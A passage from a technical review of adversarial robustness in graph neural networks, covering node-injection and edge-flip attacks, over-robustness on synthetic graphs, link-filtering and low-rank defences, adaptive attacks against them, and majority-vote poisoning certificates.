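The constant $\lambda$ sets how much damage the attacker gives up to make the new nodes resemble their neighbours. On Cora, the best of the defences that remove dissimilar links was 85.7% accurate without an attack and 83.1% accurate under ordinary injection with PGD. Adding the homophily term to PGD lowered accuracy to 52.6%, and the strongest variant lowered it to 42.2%. The modified attacks were slightly weaker than the ordinary ones against an undefended GCN. These were evasion tests, so the model was fixed, and the test nodes were absent from training.

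If the attacker connects real accounts instead of inventing new ones, the added accounts have realistic features. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tests an injection attack that can only add real users from other graphs in the dataset. No altered test graph had a lower homophily score than the training graphs, so a filter based on low homophily would not have flagged any of them.

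*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) also defends injection as the realistic kind of attack, but its budget allows attacks that few fake accounts could carry out. The new nodes have features of zero and only pass information between existing nodes. The attacker looks at the model's outputs $Z$ once, computes the main eigenvector of $ZZ^\top$, and uses its entries as the weights of the new links. Against a linearised GCN on Cora, the attack lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points when the new nodes equalled 1% of the existing ones, and by 41.6 points at 5%, or 135 new nodes.

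Random weights did nearly as well at 5%, with a drop of 33.3 points, and beat the best of four existing injection attacks, which reached 28.3. Much of the damage must therefore come from the budget, which limits the sum of the squared weights. A budget that allows one link of weight 1 also allows 100 links of weight 0.1, with a total weight of 10. A traffic network may contain such weights, but a social network user cannot follow an account with a weight of 0.1. Kohli and Sikdar acknowledge that zero features are easy to detect and that filtering the input would prevent the worst effects. They argue that the danger is real because common software accepts weighted links without checking them.

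### When the right answer changes

All these constraints concern whether someone would notice the attack. Gosch and colleagues instead ask whether the altered graph still supports the node's original class. A node's links are evidence about its class, so if most of them change, a good classifier should change its prediction.

To make this precise, they compare the model with a reference classifier that gives the right answer for any graph. If both are correct on the clean graph, an attack can have these outcomes:

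| | Model changes its prediction | Model keeps its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer stays the same | adversarial example | robust |
| Right answer changes | not counted as an adversarial example | over-robust |

Over-robustness means that a model keeps its prediction even after the evidence favors a different one. Standard tests count this as robustness, so a model that ignores links altogether gets a perfect score against any attack on them.

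Nobody has a reference classifier for Cora, so Gosch and colleagues generated graphs for which they could calculate one. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, each assigned to one of two classes with equal probability. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% if they are not, which gives each node about as many links of each kind as in Cora. The features come from two overlapping normal distributions whose centres are $K$ standard deviations apart. Since all the probabilities are known, one can compute the most likely class of any node exactly, and no classifier can be more accurate on average than one that always chooses that class.

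Take a node whose only two links go to class A. A link to a given node is 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely if both nodes belong to the same class. Each link to class A therefore multiplies the odds of A by 4.2, and each link to class B divides them by 4.2. The missing links nearly cancel out when the classes are equally large. Ignoring the features for now, an attacker who adds links to class B has this effect:

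| False links to B | Odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6 | 95% |
| 1 | 4.2 | 81% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 19% |

After three false links, the best possible classifier should choose B unless the node's features favour A by more than 4.2 to 1. With $K=1$, this happens for only about one node in six. Switching to B after three false links is therefore usually the right response to the evidence, although switching after only one is an error caused by the attack.

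Gosch and colleagues added links from each test node to nodes of the other class and counted the test nodes whose correct class changed. The table gives this count as a percentage of test nodes, along with the best accuracy possible from features alone.

| | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without links | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 |
| 1 link added | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
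| 3 links added | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 |
| As many as the degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 |
| Degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 |

At Nettack's budget of degree plus two, nearly every node's right answer could change unless its features were very informative.

They then calculated how much of the measured robustness of real models was over-robustness. Suppose a model keeps its prediction through four false links, but the right answer changes at the third. Only the first two links count as genuine robustness, so half of the measured total is over-robustness. With $K=0.5$ and a budget equal to the node's degree, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness. Adding label propagation reduced this share to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

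These figures depend on the attack. Gosch and colleagues measured over-robustness by linking each target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features, an attack that hardly affects a GCN. Under Nettack, which changes the GCN's prediction after fewer edits, the share was 11.4%. The attack with similar nodes also leaves the homophily measure of Chen and colleagues almost unchanged, so a target's correct class may have changed in a graph that passes that test.

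For papers with only one link in the real Cora-ML network, a similar attack needed a median of more than ten false links to change the GCN's prediction. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant papers are over-robust, but they can't confirm this without a reference classifier.

### What large budgets still show

This objection matters for the experiments with Nettack and with the attack on single nodes in DeepWalk, whose budgets were the target's degree plus two and plus three, respectively. It is clearest on PolBlogs, where the blogs have no word features. If a blog with 27 links gains 29 to the opposing political camp, nearly any method that relies on links should move it to that camp. After random links to the other camp were added, a GCN classified only 36% of the targets correctly, and much of the drop in accuracy may be a reasonable response to those links.

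Nettack lowered the share further, to 6%. On the synthetic graphs, the right answer doesn't depend on which nodes of the other class the attacker chooses. If the same is roughly true of PolBlogs, the extra 30-point drop is better evidence of a weakness in the GCN than the whole drop, although Nettack could also delete links. The comparison with random flips is less helpful for the attack on single nodes in DeepWalk, because random flips on Cora-ML would spread the false links over several classes, while a deliberate attack can concentrate them on one.

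Defenders of plain budgets can reply that a paper's subject doesn't change when someone forges its citations. The reference classifier gives the most likely class on the assumption that all the links arose honestly, which is false once an attacker has added some. A bank that clears a fraudster because of his false connections has made a costly mistake, even if no classifier could have done better with the same data. Tests with large budgets are therefore a fair way to measure the harm an attacker can do, but a poor way to measure how much of it a better model could prevent.

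Gosch and colleagues also found genuine adversarial examples within the same budgets. When they adjusted for perturbations that changed the correct answer, the ranking of models by robustness stayed the same under strong attacks but sometimes changed under weak ones.

The objection applies less to poisoning that works through the model's weights. Gosch and colleagues studied evasion, where new nodes are added to the graph but the model stays fixed. A GCN that learned its weights from a graph with links altered by Metattack did badly even on the clean graph, where the right answers can't have changed.

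Smaller budgets avoid much of the problem. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, a single change by Nettack made a retrained GCN misclassify 33.5% of its targets on Cora. On the synthetic graphs, one added link changed the right answer for at most 14.3% of nodes, even when the features were almost useless. On arXiv, Geisler and colleagues' attack on single nodes usually succeeded, even after retraining, with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, or three flips for a paper with 12 links. Three false links can rarely outweigh 12 real ones unless the paper's neighbours were already divided between classes.

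## Defences, adaptive attacks and certificates, 2019–2026

Most of the experiments described so far attacked undefended models. From 2019 onwards, researchers proposed dozens of defences for graph models and usually tested them with existing attacks such as Nettack and Metattack. Research on images had already shown that such tests mislead, because a defence can look strong when nobody has attacked it properly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke seven of the nine image defences they examined, because these defences had only obscured the gradients that attackers follow. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then showed that even adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, are easy to get wrong.

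### Removing links between dissimilar nodes

Wu and colleagues built a defence on their finding that attacks tend to link nodes with dissimilar features. They began with one Cora-ML paper that a GCN classified correctly and confidently. After Nettack altered the graph, a retrained GCN chose a wrong class with a confidence of 0.998. They then trained a GCN on the same altered graph but let it learn a weight for every link. This GCN gave low weights to most links between papers with few words in common, and it classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912.

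Learning a weight for every link adds many parameters, so they replaced it with a fixed rule. If $S_u$ is the set of words in paper $u$, the Jaccard similarity of two papers is

$$J_{uv} = \frac{|S_u\cap S_v|}{|S_u\cup S_v|}$$

The defence removes every link with $J_{uv}=0$ before training. In one example, Nettack attacked a paper with three links. It deleted a link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. The defence removes both added links, but it can't restore the deleted one.

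The table gives the share of 40 target papers that a GCN classified correctly after training on the altered graph.

| Attack | Cora-ML, no defence | Cora-ML, filter | Citeseer, no defence | Citeseer, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 2.5% | 60.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| FGSM | 2.5% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| JSMA | 0% | 77.5% | 5.0% | 77.5% |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 75.0% | 2.5% | 80.0% |

The filter barely changed accuracy on clean graphs, from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. But none of these attacks tried to avoid the filter. An attacker who knows the rule can restrict the search to papers that share at least one word with the target. Two papers with 50 words each and one word in common have a similarity of 1/99, which is enough to pass. A higher threshold would stop some of these links but would also remove more real ones. The filter also cannot help on PolBlogs,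 where the blogs have no words to compare.

Better features may improve filtering. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* proposes using features from language models to filter the poisoned graph, and reports that accuracy sometimes rose above its level on the unpoisoned graph. The study assumes the attacker doesn't know the victim's model, which makes the test easier than one where the attacker knows about the filter.

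### Low-rank and learned graphs

Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, started from a different observation. Nettack's changes mostly affect the small singular values of the adjacency matrix. Their defence, SVD-GCN, keeps only the $r$ largest singular values and trains a GCN on the resulting matrix:

$$A_r = \sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top$$

A low-rank approximation keeps patterns that involve many nodes, such as a densely linked community, because they produce large singular values. It mostly removes a single false link between two ordinary nodes. Low rank may not be enough, since DeepWalk's short vectors already amount to a low-rank approximation of its own matrix, and Nettack harmed DeepWalk about as much as it harmed a GCN.

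Pro-GNN, by Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), learns a cleaned graph $S$ and the GCN's weights $\theta$ together. In effect, it minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta,S) + \beta_1\|S-A\|_F^2 + \frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\Big\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\|^2 + \beta_3\|S\|_* + \beta_4\|S\|_1$$

The $\beta_1$ term keeps $S$ close to the graph the defender received. The $\beta_2$ term penalises links between nodes with different features $x_i$ and $x_j$, so it acts as a gradual version of the Jaccard filter. The last two terms favour a matrix with small singular values and few links.

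Training alternates between updating the GCN's weights and updating the graph $S$. After each gradient step on $S$, Pro-GNN subtracts a fixed amount from all its singular values and sets negative results to zero. If that amount is 1, the values 5, 3, 2 and 0.5 become 4, 2, 1 and 0. Pro-GNN then shrinks the link weights in the same way and clips them to the range from 0 to 1. The defender has no clean graph, so after a poisoning attack the $\beta_1$ term pulls $S$ towards the poisoned one.

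### An attack for each defence

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 defences in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*. They chose seven of the most popular before running any experiments, and designed attacks against them.

| Defence | How it works | How the attack gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | removes links between dissimilar nodes | considers only links that the filter keeps |
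| SVD-GCN | trains on a low-rank matrix | favours links that survive the approximation |
| Pro-GNN | learns a cleaned graph | leaves out the low-rank term while searching |
| GNNGuard | lowers the weight of links between dissimilar nodes in every layer | lets the gradient reach links below the cut-off |
| RGCN | represents nodes as normal distributions and gives uncertain features less weight | follows the gradient directly, with a fix for numerical instability |
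| GRAND | trains on copies of the data with randomly hidden features | uses the same random choices in every round of the search |
| Soft-Median-GDC | replaces the average over neighbours with a soft median | computes distances to all nodes, so that every possible link has a gradient |

Several of these attacks change the defence to get a useful gradient, use the changed version to search for harmful flips, and then test those flips on the original defence.

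The attack on SVD-GCN shows how this works. The gradient of a singular value decomposition is very unstable, so Mujkanovic and colleagues estimate how much of a new link the approximation would keep. If $v_1,\dots,v_r$ are the eigenvectors that the defence keeps, the attack gives node $i$ the score $w_i = \sum_k v_{ki}^2$ and a flip between $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$W_{ij} = \frac{w_i+w_j}{2}$$

In a star graph where one hub links to nine other nodes, the hub's score is 1 and each outer node's score is 1/9 when $r=2$. By this estimate, a false link between two outer nodes keeps 11% of its strength, while a link between the hub and an unrelated node with a score of 0 keeps 50%. An attacker would therefore do better to use hubs, and the most damaging flips against SVD-GCN did mostly add links to high-degree nodes.

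A first version of the attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour, while breaking SVD-GCN took three days. Breaking Pro-GNN required combining several techniques. Edge flips computed against one trained copy worked only if the victim model used the same random seed, so the attack trained several copies and picked one at random for each gradient step.

To poison the whole graph, Mujkanovic and colleagues also introduced Meta-PGD, which combines PGD's fractional flips with Metattack's differentiation through training. Unlike Metattack, it can revise earlier flips. They also retrained models on graphs from evasion attacks, and counted the strongest result at each budget. For single targets they used only retraining on evasion-attack graphs, so those poisoning results may understate what an attacker could do.

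### How much robustness remained

The adaptive attacks were compared with attacks on an ordinary GCN whose flips the defended model then received.

 

The attacks designed for each defence reduced measured robustness by 40% on average. This figure summarises results over many budgets and is not a drop in accuracy at one budget. For attacks on the whole graph, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of flips and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the links. Beyond the point where the two meet, a defender would get higher accuracy by ignoring the links.

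An undefended GCN also has some robustness by this measure, so the 60% that remained doesn't show how much the defences helped. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN under the strongest global attacks, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some cases, but a smaller one than their inventors had reported. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the settings of each defence and of the GCN to resist the attacks, so the comparison was fair to the defences.

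SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the links, about 100 flips on the version of the network tested. In the main comparison, where the attacker could change 2.5% of the links for poisoning and 5% for evasion, its accuracy was 24% in one of the two global tests and 9% in the other. Random guessing among the seven classes would give about 14%.

In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a defence did more damage than any attack transferred from another model. But edge flips computed against Pro-GNN transferred well, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. Failing the test shows that a defence is not robust, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made for it.

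These results assume an attacker who knows the data, the model and the defence. Spammers rarely know that much, so a filter that stops only standard attacks may still be useful against them, but it can't be used to claim worst-case robustness. Apart from one attack on the larger arXiv network, the tests cover only Cora-ML and Citeseer, and some defences did much better on one of these two than on the other.

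### Adversarial training and the memory of the clean graph

Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training, the main defence for images. On a graph, this means training the model on the most damaging link changes within a budget. They argue that the gains reported so far came from additional tricks such as self-training, in which a model also learns from predicted labels for unlabelled nodes.

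In 2023, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues raised the more basic objection that a model can look robust in transductive evasion tests by memorising the clean graph. Adversarial training combined with self-training encourages this, because the links keep changing during training while the features and predicted labels stay the same.

Under poisoning, the defender has no clean graph to remember, and adversarial training may help the attacker. If an attacker adds three false links to a paper and the defender trains against all changes of up to two link flips, the model never trains on the clean graph, which is three flips away. Instead, it learns to give stable predictions on graphs that all contain at least one of the false links.

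An adaptive poisoning attack on an adversarially trained graph model would also require a lot of computation. If training takes 200 steps and each contains an attack of 20 steps, the attacker has to differentiate through 4,000 attack steps as well as the training steps. For now, a lack of successful attacks on these models is therefore weak evidence that they resist poisoning.

### A defence tested in 2026

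Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, return to removing suspicious links, but their detector learns on one graph and then works on others. Their defence, ProGAP, uses PGD to add false links to a large graph and trains the detector to recognise them. The detector combines the similarity of two nodes' features with a score computed from their surroundings.

On a new graph, ProGAP keeps the detector's weights fixed and learns only a classifier and two small vectors, called prompts. It adds the prompts to the features of nodes in vulnerable neighbourhoods, where many nodes have few links or little in common with their neighbours. It then removes links with low scores and trains the classifier on the rest.

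Against standard attacks, ProGAP was the most accurate method in 22 of 28 tests. When Metattack changed 50% of the links in Cora-ML, ProGAP trained on PubMed reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 41.9% for Jaccard-GCN and 72.8% for the best competing defence. In the more demanding test, the attacker knows everything about the defence. The table gives percentage accuracy after adaptive poisoning.

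| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.7 | 45.6 | 64.8 | 82.5 |
| SVD-GCN | 56.7 | 45.9 | 67.4 | 79.5 |
| GNNGuard | 62.1 | 48.8 | 66.7 | out of memory |
| GRAND | 45.7 | 49.5 | 27.8 | 80.7 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 63.7 | 59.8 | 70.4 | out of memory |
| ProGAP | 72.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 84.6 |

ProGAP leads on every network, but the attacks used for the table were probably not very strong. On Cora-ML, SVD-GCN did better than the undefended GCN, although Mujkanovic and colleagues had cut its accuracy below 24% by changing only 2% of the links. On PubMed, even the undefended GCN lost less than two points from its clean accuracy of 84.0%. GRAND's accuracy of 27.8% on Cora-ML hardly varied between runs and was the same under evasion, so the model may have predicted a single class throughout.

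Xue and colleagues also don't state the budget for these tests or explain how the attack handles ProGAP's threshold, which blocks the gradient of every link it removes. The adaptive comparison omits the three defences that came closest to ProGAP under standard attacks. Testing against an informed attacker improves on the practice of 2019, but the tests used only one attack method, and a better one might succeed.

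### Proof by majority vote

A robustness certificate avoids this problem because it covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented. Levine and Feizi (2021) developed what is now the dominant method for poisoned image data. It splits the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and decides each prediction by a vote among the models. A poisoned image falls into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

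Suppose 13 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on a node, and the result is 9 to 4. If an attacker poisons one part and its model switches sides, the vote becomes 8 to 5. A second switch makes it 7 to 6, and the prediction still stands. A third would make it 6 to 7. The certificate therefore guarantees the prediction against any two changes, but not against three. In practice, three changes might still fail, because each has to land in a different part and change that model's vote.

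In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the number of safe changes is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the competing class has the lower number and 0 otherwise. With 9 votes to 5, two changes could produce a tie, which the leading class wins only if it has the lower number. The certificate therefore covers two changes in that case and one otherwise.

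The proof holds however clever the attacker is and whatever kind of model votes. But training must be deterministic, with fixed random seeds, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. One change also must not move other data between parts. If links were assigned to parts by their position in a list, inserting one link at the top could shift all the others and change every model.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing a link's part from the features of the two nodes it joins. Adding or deleting a link then affects exactly one part, and moving a link, which deletes one and adds another, affects at most two. The method relies on the features being genuine, so the certificate covers false links and labels but not false features.

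Other ways of dividing a graph let one link affect more parts. If each part held a group of nodes and all their neighbours, a link between two groups would appear in both parts. Each false link could then change two votes, so a 9 to 4 result would be safe against only one such link. If the parts also included neighbours of neighbours, a link could appear in many more of them.

### Too little graph to divide

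A vote among $k$ models, each trained on a separate part of the data, can withstand at most $k/2$ changes, even if all the models agree, so a strong certificate needs many parts. Image datasets are large enough for this. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, each model still learns from 50 images, and half of the test predictions are correct and provably safe against 392 changed labels.

In the experiments of Gosch and colleagues, Cora-ML has 843 training labels. Splitting these into 80 parts leaves each model about ten labels for seven classes, and the models' vote is right about 40% of the time, compared with 78.8% for one GCN trained on all the data. Splitting the links into 50 parts leaves each model about 160 links for 2,810 papers, so most papers have none.

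A certificate against false links also has to beat a trivial alternative, a network that uses only the words and so can't be harmed by any change to the links. That network classifies 74.0% of the test papers in Cora-ML correctly. Li and colleagues (2025) had already applied voting to graphs, but when Gosch and colleagues ran that method, its certified accuracy was lower than the words-only network's accuracy on every dataset they compared.

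Their own method, ST-GPA, fills in the missing data separately within each part. For labels, it works in three stages:

1. Spread the part's few labels along the links, and keep the 50 most confident predictions for each class as extra labels.
2. Train a GCN on the enlarged set and add its most confident predictions in the same way.
3. Train the final model, which casts the part's vote.

The proof still holds because no part uses data from another. A changed label may produce many wrong extra labels, but they all stay in the same part, so together they can change only one vote.

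For links, ST-GPA trains a GCN on the part and adds links between papers that the GCN confidently places in the same class. It can add up to 20 times as many links as the original graph has. With 800 parts, each Cora-ML model gets about ten real citations and up to 160,000 predicted ones. The certificate is therefore strong largely because each model hardly uses the real graph. The method's gain over the words-only network probably comes more from averaging over papers of the same predicted class than from the citations themselves.

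With ST-GPA, the vote's accuracy without an attack recovered to 70–80% in most tests. In the main experiments on Cora-ML, the vote could cover at most 40 changed labels (with 80 parts) or 400 added or deleted links (with 800 parts), each about 5% of the total. Certified accuracy falls towards zero as the attack budget approaches these limits, because only predictions on which nearly all the models agree can be safe at such budgets.

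Covering labels and links together is harder. On the small networks, only about ten parts were practical, and almost no prediction was provably safe against even one change. PubMed could be split into 200 or more parts. ST-GPA also depends on homophily. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when at least 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did.

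A certificate may understate how robust a model is. When Gosch and colleagues tried Meta-PGD flips computed on an ordinary GCN, the voting models lost hardly any accuracy. But these flips were not designed for the vote, so the result doesn't show how far the true limit lies above the proven one. Nobody has yet built an adaptive attack that accounts for both the division into parts and the training of hundreds of models.

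### Certificates for very wide networks

Voting certificates don't cover a single GCN trained in the usual way. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) certified single models against poisoned features, and Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to changed labels. Both methods rely on the fact that a neural network with infinitely wide layers trains like a kernel method, a simpler model that predicts from weighted similarities to the training nodes. The neural tangent kernel is the formula for these similarities.

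This removes the main obstacle in the bi-level problem, because a set of equations and inequalities now describes the result of training, replacing a long sequence of gradient steps. For attacks on labels, the search for the worst attack becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 if the attacker flips a given label and 0 if not. The solution is exact for the infinitely wide network but only approximate for a real one.

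This certificate requires so much computation that it is limited to very small problems. Gosch and colleagues compared it with ST-GPA on a two-class version of Cora-ML, where the kernel method can handle only about 20 to 40 labels. With 5% of the labels changed, certified accuracy was 68.7% for the kernel method and 66.5% for ST-GPA, although ST-GPA's result varied by 17.8 points between runs. With 10% changed, the figures were 32.6% and 36.2%. If the two classes are about the same size, a model that always predicts the same class would be right about half the time however the labels were changed, so neither certificate is useful at 10%.

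### No certificate for DeepWalk

None of these results covers an unsupervised embedding. The defences protect graph neural networks that classify nodes, and the poisoning certificates guarantee predicted classes. The Jaccard filter could clean a graph before DeepWalk trains on it if the nodes have features, but the experiments above did not test this.

The voting proof works for any classifier, so it extends easily to node embeddings when only the labels may have been poisoned. A defender could train DeepWalk once, divide the labels among several logistic regressions and combine their predictions by vote.

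False links are much harder to handle. With 50 parts, the 160 links in each part of Cora-ML touch at most 320 of the 2,810 papers. A GCN can still use the words in the other papers, but DeepWalk learns only from links, so it can't learn vectors for them. With only five parts, the average paper would have about one link in each part, but the certificate could cover at most two link flips. Even then, it would guarantee only the predicted class, so someone using the vectors to recommend new links would have no guarantee.
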